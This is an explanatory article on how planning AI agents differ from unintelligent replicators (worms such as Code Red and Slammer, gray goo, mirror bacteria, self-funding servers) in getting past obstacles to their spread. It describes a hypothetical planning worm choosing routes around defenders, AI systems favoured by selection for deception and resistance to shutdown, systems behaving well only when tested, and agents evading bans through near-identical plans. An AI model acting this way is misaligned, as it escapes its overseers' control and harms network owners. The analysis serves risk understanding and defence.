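# How planning AI agents overcome obstacles to their own expansion, and how they differ from replicators without intelligence

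## What are a replicator, an agent and a plan?

A replicator is a system that makes copies of itself. Bacteria do it by dividing, biological viruses by making cells produce more viruses, and computer worms by sending working copies of themselves to other machines. These replicators need no intelligence, and they spread until something stops them, such as a lack of food, immunity in the host or a security update. An AI agent that plans could in principle work out beforehand what would stop it and act on that, which a bacterium or a worm cannot do. Researchers disagree about how much difference this makes.

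Expansion is growth in the number of a system's copies or in the resources it controls. A program that takes over more and more computing time is expanding even if it never copies itself. An obstacle is anything that prevents or slows expansion. Some obstacles are passive limits, such as a full disk, and others are deliberate resistance by people who have noticed the expansion. Expansion is runaway when people do not want it and cannot stop it with the means they have, so whether it is runaway depends on the defenders as well as on the system.

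### From von Neumann's automata to planning agents

The theory of artificial replicators starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s was looking for principles for designing immensely complex machines. Self-reproduction seemed like a way to get them. But a machine needs a description of whatever it builds, so a machine that builds itself seems to need a description that contains a description of itself, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains how von Neumann avoided this regress. His design uses a tape both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. A building unit, A, reads the tape and builds whatever machine it describes; a copying unit, B, duplicates the tape without interpreting it; and a control unit, C, runs the other two. If φ(X) is a tape that describes machine X, then the machine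 A + B + C, given the tape φ(A + B + C), builds another A + B + C and supplies it with a copy of the tape.

The design also shows how variation arises. A machine can include a further device, D, that plays no part in copying but is also described on the tape. A random error in the description of D produces a machine that has an altered D and passes the change on to its offspring. An error in the description of A, B or C usually produces a machine that cannot reproduce. Von Neumann never ran the design. His detailed version used a grid of cells, and one machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 of them. The first implementation, which was simplified, dates from 1995.

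Simpler replicators ran much sooner. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a physics lecturer from Oslo, used the computer at von Neumann's institute in Princeton to run populations of numbers that copied themselves along a row of squares and mutated when they collided. These were the first experiments in evolution on a computer. In biology, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* traces much of what Richard Dawkins wrote about replicators in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to a book George Williams had published ten years earlier. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, credits the first computer worms to John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox, who in 1982 described programs that moved between office workstations, delivering mail and shutting off idle machines. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described the best-known feared replicator, gray goo, a swarm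 of tiny self-copying machines that consumes the living world. None of these systems plans, but planning became central when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. On that view, a system might copy itself because copies are useful to it, even if no one built it to spread.

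### A worm meets a locked machine

A worm is a program that runs on its own and travels from machine to machine over a network, whereas a computer virus adds itself to other programs and runs when they run. A worm might spread through an office by exploiting a flaw in a program that all the machines share, then reach a machine whose owner has repaired the flaw. What happens next depends on what sort of system the worm is.

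If the worm is a fixed replicator, one that simply repeats what it does, the attempt fails, and so will every later attempt, because each will be the same. The worm can still do damage by spreading to machines that have the flaw. According to Spafford, the Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged machines and networks as it replicated on thousands of computers. A fixed replicator can also be complex. A programmer can give a worm ten ways in and a rule for choosing among them, but the programmer has to think of all ten, and the worm cannot find another once the owners have closed them. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, point out that the malicious programs of their day often changed their appearance from copy to copy while every copy did the same things. A defence that recognises the behaviour therefore works against the whole population at once.

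An evolving replicator changes over generations by inherited variation and selection. Its copies differ, their descendants inherit the differences, and some copies leave more descendants than others. A typical copy of the evolving worm fails at the locked machine, just as the fixed worm does. But among a million copies, a few carry copying errors. If one of those errors happens to open another route, that copy gets in and its descendants inherit the route, so the population gets past the obstacle without any copy having worked out how.

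Replicators that adapt by mutation fail often, because most mutations are harmful, and very few leave ordinary machine code working. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria needed about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. They estimated that computer viruses could pass through that many generations within weeks, but they knew of no malicious program that evolved new functions by design, only of some chance corruptions that left a working variant. Evolving replicators do exist in artificial worlds, where code is more likely to work after a mutation. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews evoloops, patterns on a grid that in 1999 showed natural selection among varying offspring. The review uses "self-replication" for identical copies and "self-reproduction" for copies that can vary; the word "replicator"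 covers both.

A planning agent predicts what would work and does that. To predict, it needs a model of which machines exist, what runs on them, who looks after them and what tends to happen when a program takes a given action. At the locked machine, the planning worm compares its options by their likely results. It predicts that exploiting the repaired flaw will fail, so it does not try. Asking the administrator for an account might work, and so might waiting, if people in this office sometimes reinstall machines from an old disk. Using other machines instead may serve just as well. The worm takes the option with the best forecast, watches what happens and revises its model if the forecast was wrong.

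In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) draws much the same distinctions among living things, which he places on the floors of a tower. "Darwinian" creatures, on the ground floor, have designs that only natural selection can improve. "Skinnerian" creatures, one floor up, try out actions during their own lives and repeat the ones that work. "Popperian" creatures first reject the worst options in their heads, which, in Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A Skinnerian worm would record which routes had worked and favour them. It would adapt faster than an evolving population, but it would still have to fail in the real network before it learned anything, and a failure that alerted the administrator might get it removed. Dennett insists that Popperian preselection can work only if the creature's inner model holds a good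 deal of information about the outer world, so a planning worm with a false picture of the network will choose badly.

These categories overlap. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) prefers to treat the floors of Dennett's tower as nested, so that a creature that learns by trial and error is still a Darwinian one. Likewise, a planning agent that copies itself with occasional errors is also an evolving replicator, and its descendants could come to differ from it in unplanned ways. Godfrey-Smith also discusses a kind of learning that Dennett's tower leaves out, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell and the food. The dogs predicted the food without planning, because they did not compare courses of action.

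### Goals and plans

Planning means comparing the predicted results of different sequences of actions before acting. The agent judges those results by its goals. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else.

If the planning worm's owner has set it to count the office machines that run out-of-date software, that count is its final goal. Getting into the locked machine and having copies around the network to do the counting are instrumental goals. If the administrator hands over a complete inventory, the worm no longer needs either one to get the count, and a consistent planner drops both. The inventory would make no difference to a worm whose final goal is to be present on as many machines as possible, except perhaps by showing it where to spread. Someone who watched only the copying would have trouble telling the two worms apart.

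*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chooses and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other. If it chooses right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so a mouse that cares about cheese goes right. If the two cheese probabilities are swapped and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left. A longer plan links many such forecasts, and an early mistake spoils the later ones that depend on it.

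### What "goal-directed" commits one to

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. Kenton and colleagues test for this by asking whether a system would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse passes this test, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Calling a system goal-directed in this sense is a claim about what it would do under changed conditions, and doesn't imply that it has consciousness, feelings or malice.

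The same test distinguishes the worms. If administrators change the network so that the usual way in erases any copy that uses it, the fixed worm keeps sending copies that way. The planning worm, once it has evidence of the change, takes another route or stays put. The evolving worm is harder to classify, because each copy carries on as before while the population, if enough of it survives, shifts towards other routes. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with a thermostat. If the heater were changed to cool the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The evolving worm gets it from selection, and the fixed worm from a programmer,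 who may well plan and can release a new version when the old route is blocked.

Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes the thermostat on similar grounds but includes a robotic gripper that adjusts when one of its parts becomes less responsive. It also ranks the kinds of prediction an action can be based on. A worm might register only that machines of a certain make tend to block it. A more capable one could predict what would happen if it asked for an account, and a still more capable one could work out what would have happened if it had asked last week. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) proposes a formal measure based on another of Dennett's ideas, that a system has goals to the extent that attributing them to it helps explain what it does.

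*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a serious objection to all such schemes. Any system with inputs and outputs can be described as if it pursued a goal, and whether the description means anything depends on standards that somebody has to choose, including a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. This seems right about the label "agent", but it matters less when we ask how a system responds to obstacles, because there the descriptions lead to different predictions. Anyone who thinks the fixed worm wants to spread will expect it to look for another way into the locked machine, and it will not. Beavers can mislead in the same way, because their dams look like feats of engineering. Dennett reports that when an experimenter played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

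### Language-model agents

Most AI agents in current debates are built around a language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe such an agent as a model plus software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The model plans, and the software turns its output into actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. Reid and colleagues use "planning" to mean producing outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They do not claim that the mechanism resembles human thought.

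Nothing in this loop copies the agent. To replicate, a language-model agent would have to copy its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to another machine and run the model there. A worm is built to copy itself, but for a language-model agent copying would be one of many actions its tools might allow, and the agent would need some reason to take it.

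## What stops a self-replicating system that cannot plan?

A replicator that cannot plan may still grow very fast while nothing obstructs it. It usually stops because it runs out of material or machines, its copies interfere with one another, or something removes copies faster than they multiply. Some arithmetic shows when each of these happens.

### Doubling, levelling off and dying out

If a replicator has everything it needs and its numbers double every d hours, N₀ copies become N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d) copies after t hours. One copy that doubles hourly becomes about a thousand in ten hours, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. With this exponential growth, a population that will fill its environment at hour thirty fills only about a thousandth of it at hour twenty, so a late warning leaves little time to act.

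Sooner or later the environment runs short. Suppose a worm picks office machines at random and K = 1,000 of them have the flaw it needs. Once half of those machines carry the worm, half of the attempts that would have succeeded at the start hit a machine that already has it. The growth rate per copy falls in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines still free, which gives the logistic equation:

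dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate at the start, equal to 0.693/d. The solution is N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt)). For one worm that at first doubles every hour, the numbers are:

| Hours | Copies with no limit | Copies with 1,000 vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The two columns are almost the same for the first few hours, so an observer can infer very little from early growth about where it will end.

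A replicator that levels off has still reached nearly everything it could reach. For it to die out, its copies must disappear before they replace themselves. Epidemiologists call the average number of successors a copy leaves before it stops working the reproduction number, or R. Over fifty generations, a thousand copies shrink to about five if R is 0.9 and grow to about 117,000 if R is 1.1. When R is below one, a single copy gives rise to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, counting itself, which is ten when R is 0.9. When R is above one, the population can still die out by chance while it is small, but otherwise it grows until something lowers R.

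Defenders can therefore stop the spread without destroying every copy or protecting every host. If each copy would leave four successors when every host is vulnerable, protecting just over three quarters of the hosts brings R below one. In general, defenders must protect more than 1 − 1/R of the hosts, where R is the value when every host is vulnerable. They can also lower R by finding and removing copies sooner, which gives each copy less time to spread.

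### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, more than two weeks after Microsoft had released a repair. The first version spread slowly because its author had mistakenly made its random-number generator start from the same value in every copy, so all the copies probed the same addresses in the same order (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). Most of the machines they tried were already infected or immune. On 19 July a second version appeared, identical except that each copy started from a different value. It infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

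The worm's own code ended that outbreak. At midnight UTC, the copies switched from spreading to attacking a White House web address. Growth was already slowing, but *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) concludes that the worm would have infected more machines without the cutoff. The attack also failed, as it was easy to disable: the worm targeted a fixed IP address and first checked that a server was answering there.

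Code Red started spreading again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight, fewer than in July. Moore and colleagues think repairs explain the drop. They had been checking a random sample of the machines infected in July, and had found that owners were slow to repair them despite heavy news coverage. The repaired share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm came back.

An unrelated worm released that August, CodeRedII, aimed seven of every eight probes at addresses similar to its own, where machines were more likely to run the same software. The programmer had fixed that ratio, so the worm would have kept probing nearby addresses even if every machine there were immune.

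Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red, which had to wait for an answer from each machine before it could send itself. Slammer fitted into one small packet and needed no answer, so each copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that early copies averaged about 4,000 packets a second each. Their technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), says the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes the worm had infected over 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

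These figures are roughly consistent. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so about one in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. At 4,000 random probes a second, a copy would find one every 14 seconds, which implies a doubling time of about ten seconds. To keep R below one at the start, defenders would have had to shut down the average copy within those 14 seconds. By the same calculation, they would have had a little under an hour to shut down the average copy of Code Red.

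Many sites were blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which was quick by human standards. The blocking relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The worm's own traffic had already slowed its spread, because after about three minutes its copies were sending a combined 55 million probes a second and competing for the same bandwidth. The congestion contributed to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures, although the worm carried no destructive instructions.

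Blocking the network port that Slammer used also caused little disruption, because few people needed it. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer could have had that protection only through luck or its author's foresight. Neither Slammer nor Code Red could look for a second flaw when the first no longer let it spread, though a worm driven by a language model might.

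### Gray goo

In 1986 Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas later tried to calculate how fast this could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), where "ecophagy" means the eating of the ecosystem.

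He started with the smallest machine he thought could copy itself, about 70 million atoms, and assumed it could build its own mass in 100 seconds. The carbon in living things would supply about 7 × 10³² such machines, which is 109 doublings from the first. If every new part went to work as soon as it was finished, one machine could convert the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The fastest-growing bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide and can eat only certain foods.

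That estimate leaves out heat. Freitas expected the machines to give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. This matters little while there are few machines, but if they keep working at the same speed, each doubling of their number also doubles the heat they give off per second. The last doublings would cook the organic matter they need. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, the job would take about 20 months. If they worked faster, they would give off more heat and be easier to notice.

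The heat limit depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. Drexler had suggested that a process might in theory give off a thousand times less heat. At that level, the final doubling could take only about 1,000 seconds without boiling the world's water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He expected machines able to digest every kind of living matter to be inefficient, because the chemistry of living matter is so varied.

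Distance and a shortage of sulphur would also slow the spread. Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need roughly a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced points would cut that to about six hours, but someone would have to organise the release. Existing designs also needed more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

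Defenders can also use the threshold of one. If a defensive machine needs ten seconds to find and destroy a replicator, and a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the replicators' total mass can keep the replicator population constant. Freitas preferred defensive machines that were built and placed in advance and could not copy themselves.

In one of Freitas's scenarios, solar-powered replicators float in the air and build copies of themselves from its gases. Their growth stops being exponential once they block so much sunlight that they shade one another. But the population would go from blocking one per cent of the sunlight to nearly all of it in about three and a half hours, so a system that monitored only dimming would leave very little time to act. Freitas suggested that dust monitors might detect the machines much earlier.

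All of this is theory about machines that nobody has built, and Drexler came to think that nobody would have much reason to build them. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that small robot arms fixed inside a desktop factory would make products more simply than free-roaming replicators. An arm taken out of the factory would do nothing, and the factory could not gather the purified materials it needed. In a newspaper article that month, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", but accepted that physical law did not forbid it. Phoenix, quoted in an Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), said that a runaway replicator could come only from deliberate and difficult engineering, and worried more about people using the factories to mass-produce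 weapons.

This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but a weaker one if someone does the difficult engineering on purpose, which Phoenix treated as a more distant problem.

### Mirror bacteria

Many replicators are harmless because other living things kill them. Most bacteria could multiply much faster than they do if predators, viruses and immune systems did not kill them. Mirror bacteria worry biologists because these checks might largely fail against them.

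Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and George Church's book *Regenesis* described mirror life as a contained system that would hardly interact with the rest of biology. That isolation once seemed reassuring, but in December 2024 *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* by Adamala and colleagues, argued that it would make mirror life dangerous.

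The worry about mirror bacteria is that natural defences would fail to recognise them. *Microbial Primer*, a short review of the subject, explains that the innate immune system, the body's first line of defence, detects bacteria when its receptors bind to molecules on them. Nearly all of those molecules have a handedness, and their mirror versions probably would not fit the receptors. The cells that engulf and digest bacteria depend on similar fits, so even a mirror bacterium that the body had detected would be hard to destroy. The same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria from many predators in soil and water.

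Much of the food available to mirror bacteria would have the wrong handedness for them, although some nutrients have no handedness. They might therefore grow slowly, but their population could still increase if deaths were rare. Suppose an ordinary bacterial population has one division for every death. A mirror version that divided a tenth as often but died a twentieth as often would have two divisions for every death, so its population would grow.

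The immune system also has a more flexible part, which makes antibodies. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine made with a chain of right-handed amino acids like the one in the outer coat of the anthrax bacterium. The vaccine produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacterium, so mammals would have some defence. But the strongest antibody responses need help from T cells, which recognise proteins only after other cells have cut them into pieces. The body probably could not cut mirror proteins, so this help would be missing.

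Drugs might work less well against mirror bacteria than against ordinary ones. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics in computer models bound less well to the mirror versions of their targets. This evidence is indirect, and no mirror bacterium exists to test it on. According to *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, laboratories have made mirror peptides and nucleic acids and have begun work on mirror enzymes. Experts disagree about how much longer it would take to make a living mirror cell.

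If someone made one and it escaped, it would need no strategy to spread, as long as R exceeded one in enough places. Whether R would be that high is uncertain, because nobody has measured the growth or survival of such an organism.

### Servers that pay their own rent

A self-replicating system may need money to copy itself, much as an organism needs food to reproduce. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and, if it has enough money, rents another server and installs a copy of itself there. Each copy has its own Bitcoin wallet. The software is designed to keep running without a human operator once somebody has started the first server.

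Every twelve hours, a copy goes through a fixed list of rules. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest copy it has on record and lets its server expire. If it has less than 30 days of prepaid rent, it buys more. Then, if it can pay for a new server and still keep enough money to run for about 90 days, it creates a child and gives it 40 per cent of the Bitcoin left after costs. The rules take some account of the future, but the programmers chose which quantity to check and how the copy responds to it.

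The researchers tested the software on one workstation, in a simulated market with a private Bitcoin network and an imitation of the company that rents out the servers. In one run they gave the first copy €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last server expired on day 153. The fleet could not have lasted indefinitely without income, because €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of server time at €98 per server per month, and copying only divides those days among more servers.

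In a second run, with income, between 40 and 80 copies were alive for most of 510 simulated days. There were 268 births and 190 deaths before the workstation crashed and ended the run. The simulation set income at ten times the servers' rent, partly because the imitation Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments. Income therefore rose with the number of servers, whereas the number of real customers would not. Only the researchers limited growth, by suspending income at 60 live servers to protect the workstation and restoring it at 40. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that the run shows the copying machinery working under favourable income, and that they left to later work the question of who would pay.

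A fleet like this would also be easy to stop. Every copy checks a shared code repository each minute and runs any new code it finds, without verifying who wrote it. Anyone who controls the repository could shut down the whole fleet with one change. The fleet also depends on a single rental company, whose staff could refuse to serve it.

### How evolution gets past an obstacle

Copying errors can get a population past an obstacle, as they did for the evolving worm at the locked machine. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues filmed this happening in bacteria for their 2016 paper, *Spatiotemporal Microbial Evolution on Antibiotic Landscapes*. They filled a 120 by 60 centimetre tray with a jelly that bacteria can swim through, and divided it into bands. The outer bands held no antibiotic, and the dose rose steeply from band to band towards the middle. They released *E. coli* at the edges.

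The bacteria spread through the first band and stopped at the border of the second. After a while, a few mutants that could tolerate the higher dose spread into the second band, and their descendants stopped at the next border until another mutant appeared. In less than two weeks, bacteria were living at about a thousand times the dose that had stopped their ancestors.

Two results showed that the process could not look ahead. Bacteria failed to adapt to the highest dose when they met it directly, without the intermediate bands. Some of the most resistant mutants could have survived in the next band but did not reach it, because they arose behind the advancing front, where less resistant neighbours had already taken the space and food.

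An example shows why the intermediate steps matter. Suppose a population makes a billion copies a day, and each particular change has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each copy. If one change is enough to get past an obstacle, about a thousand copies a day will have it, and the population will get past the obstacle almost at once.

Now suppose getting past the obstacle takes two changes, and neither helps alone. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given copy, both will occur together in one copy in 10¹² on average. At a billion copies a day, the average wait is about a thousand days. If three changes are needed at once, it is a billion days, or nearly three million years.

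These figures are based on the assumptions that the rate of copying stays constant, the changes occur independently, and a copy that has everything it needs survives to found a new lineage. The most important assumption is that a copy with only one of the two changes dies out before it can be copied again. If single changes do no harm, copies that carry one will accumulate in the population, and one of their descendants may pick up the other. In a steady population that replaces itself daily, the first copy with both changes then appears after about a month instead of a thousand days. If one change helps a little by itself, its carriers multiply and the second change follows even sooner, as it did in the tray.

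Evolution is therefore good at overcoming obstacles when each small step is useful, but bad at it when several useless steps must come first. Defenders can exploit this by combining defences so that a change that defeats one brings no benefit unless other changes defeat the rest. Doctors do something similar when they treat an infection with several drugs at once.

Even a shrinking population can produce a copy that beats the defence, and a larger population is more likely to. If a defence brings R down to 0.9, a million copies will make about nine million more before they die out. If each new copy has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a change that beats the defence, about nine of them will carry it, so a weak defence may hold for a while and then fail. A defence that brought R down to 0.1 would allow only about 110,000 more copies, and the chance that any of them carried such a change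 would be roughly one in nine.

### Selection among AI systems

The same logic could apply to AI systems, whether or not any of them can copy themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and some versions become more widely used than others, which is all that natural selection needs. Competing companies and armies will tend to keep the versions that give them an advantage. Hendrycks argues that those versions will often take over more human work, deceive people when deception is useful, and be hard to switch off.

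On this view, a system can spread without intending to. Suppose two versions of an assistant are on the market, and one makes its users more reluctant to replace it. If that version's numbers grow 20 per cent more each month than its rival's, it can go from one per cent of the market to half in a little over two years. The trait that made users reluctant spreads with it, even if no developer wanted that trait and the assistant has no goal of being used.

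Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that this looks more like domestication than life in the wild. People decide which AI systems to keep, and they can choose obedient ones, much as breeders chose docile dogs. In the example, the clinging version would not become more common if an inspector found and withdrew one in six of its copies each month. Boudry and Friederich do accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be dangerous.

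The comparison with dogs seems right for much of what happens now, but it assumes that breeders can recognize the traits they are selecting. A farmer notices when a dog bites, but a company that keeps whichever system passes its tests may keep systems that behave well only when tested, and a company in a hurry may not check carefully. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how good the tests are and whether companies can afford to reject a profitable system that fails them.

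The bacteria in the worked case had a billion chances a day, while a large AI developer trains only a handful of major models a year, and its engineers deliberately change many things at once. Selection has more to act on among variants that are easy to make, such as the many versions of an assistant that differ only in their written instructions or in a little extra training.

Even in a fleet designed for inheritance, selection can be hard to detect. Dogariu and Pouwelse let a "caution" setting, which decides how much money a server must keep in reserve when it creates a child, vary from parent to child. They concluded that selection favoured low caution, because less cautious servers had children about 50 per cent faster while income was flowing and died no more often when it stopped. But servers in the most cautious third of the range also gained ground, rising to 43 per cent of the live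 servers by day 450, against 40 per cent for the least cautious third. A single run with an artificial cap on numbers is not enough to tell whether selection favoured high or low caution.

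## What does planning add when something stands in the way?

An evolving population gets past an obstacle if some copy happens to carry the right change. A planning agent can start from the obstacle and look for an action that would remove it or a route around it. Programs could already do this on simple problems in the late 1950s.

### How an obstacle becomes a task

In 1957 Herbert Simon, Cliff Shaw and Allen Newell created the General Problem Solver, a program intended to solve any problem that people could state in precise symbols. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference and picks an action that reduces that kind of difference. Most actions have preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible. If they all hold, the program applies the action and compares again. If one does not, the program makes meeting it a subgoal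 and works on that in the same way.

Newell and Simon gave the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. Driving would close the distance to the school, but the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff do not know that the parent needs one. Telling them becomes a further subgoal, so the parent phones the shop. A system that could only repeat its usual action would keep trying to start the car.

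A subgoal can justify a step that seems to lead away from the goal. Suppose the school is just across a river and the only bridge is a kilometre upstream. A walker who had to get closer to the school with every step would stop at the bank. A walker using means-ends analysis would make reaching the bridge a subgoal, because being there is a precondition of crossing it, and would walk upstream.

Working on one subgoal at a time can also fail, as a puzzle described by the computer scientist Gerald Sussman shows. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only one block may move at a time. A program that begins with "A on B" puts C on the table and A on B, but then it cannot put B on C without taking A off again. A program that begins with "B on C" buries A under both other blocks. The solution is to put C on the table, then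 B on C, then A on B. To find it, a program has to consider how the steps affect one another as well as what each one achieves.

When subgoals do stay achieved, they save a lot of work. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Callers keep interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Similarly, an agent that has divided its plan into stable parts can fail at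 a late step and keep most of what it has done.

### Prediction, diagnosis and replanning

Means-ends analysis finds a way to deal with an obstacle, but an agent also needs to know whether it is worth using. Suppose school starts in half an hour, the repair shop needs two hours to fit a battery, and a taxi would take twenty minutes. A parent who can predict these times will call the taxi rather than wait for the repair.

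When a prediction fails, the agent can use the failure to correct its model. Suppose the parent thinks the chances are 60 per cent that the battery is flat, 30 per cent that the car is out of fuel and 10 per cent that the starter motor is broken. The parent tries the headlights, which would work only 5 per cent of the time with a flat battery but every time with either of the other faults. They work. The weights are now 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the battery, 0.3 for the fuel and 0.1 for the starter motor. Dividing each by their total, 0.43, gives 7 per cent for the battery, 70 per cent for the fuel and 23 per cent for the starter motor. After one easy test, the parent has good reason to look for petrol before buying a battery.

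The parent can then make a new plan that keeps the goal and any parts of the old plan that still work. A planner can sometimes learn from one failure what its next plan must avoid, whereas copies that fail in an evolving population leave no record of what stopped them.

To adjust its plan after a failure, a planning agent has to survive the failure or have another copy that observes it, and it has to see enough of what happened. If one copy of a planning worm goes silent, the others may not be able to tell whether an administrator deleted it or someone switched the machine off. Each case needs a different plan, and a worm that picks the wrong one may lose more copies.

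### A lock with six dials

How much planning helps depends on what the agent knows or can find out. For example, suppose a lock has six dials, each with ten settings. If the lock reacts only when all six dials are right, someone trying combinations blindly may need 10⁶ = 1,000,000 tries. If it clicks whenever a single dial reaches the right setting, they can solve one dial at a time, which takes at most 6 × 10 = 60 tries. At ten seconds a try, that is ten minutes instead of almost four months. A seventh dial would make the blind search ten times as long but add at most ten tries to the search with clicks.

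Simon used a larger version of this example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. On average, a blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries, but the search would take only 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting.

Less detailed feedback helps less. For the lock with six dials, the numbers are:

| When the lock clicks | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| Whenever one dial is right | 6 × 10 = 60 |
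| When both dials in a pair are right | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| When all three dials in a group are right | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 |
| Never; it only opens when all six are right | 1,000,000 |

Replicators without intelligence can use clicks too. If each correct setting helped a copy survive, selection would keep the correct settings one after another, much as it did with the bacteria that spread through bands of antibiotic. So when partial progress brings an immediate benefit, planning may add little except speed.

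A planner has the advantage when it can use a model in place of clicks. Suppose the lock never clicks when a dial is set correctly, but a handbook narrows each dial to two settings. The agent then needs at most 2⁶ = 64 tries, almost as few as with clicks. But the handbook has to be right about every dial. If it is right about each dial nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about all six only 53 per cent of the time. Otherwise, all 64 combinations fail, and the agent can't tell which dials the handbook got wrong.

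Without a handbook or clicks from the dials, a planner needs up to a million tries, just like a machine that goes through the combinations in order. More intelligence would not help it guess the combination, but might help it learn what a handbook would contain, for instance by buying a lock of the same make and taking it apart. If the agent only wants what is behind the lock, it might also think to ask the owner to open it.

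Defenders can therefore slow a planner down by revealing less about why an attempt failed. Suppose a stranger has to guess a user name from 1,000 possible names and that user's password from 1,000 possible passwords. The stranger needs at most 2,000 tries if the login page reports a wrong name and a wrong password separately, but may need a million if it gives the same message for both mistakes.

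### When people forbid one plan

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that forbidding a planning agent's unwanted behavior often fails, because an agent whose goal stays the same will switch to the best plan the ban doesn't cover. That plan may be nearly the same as the forbidden one.

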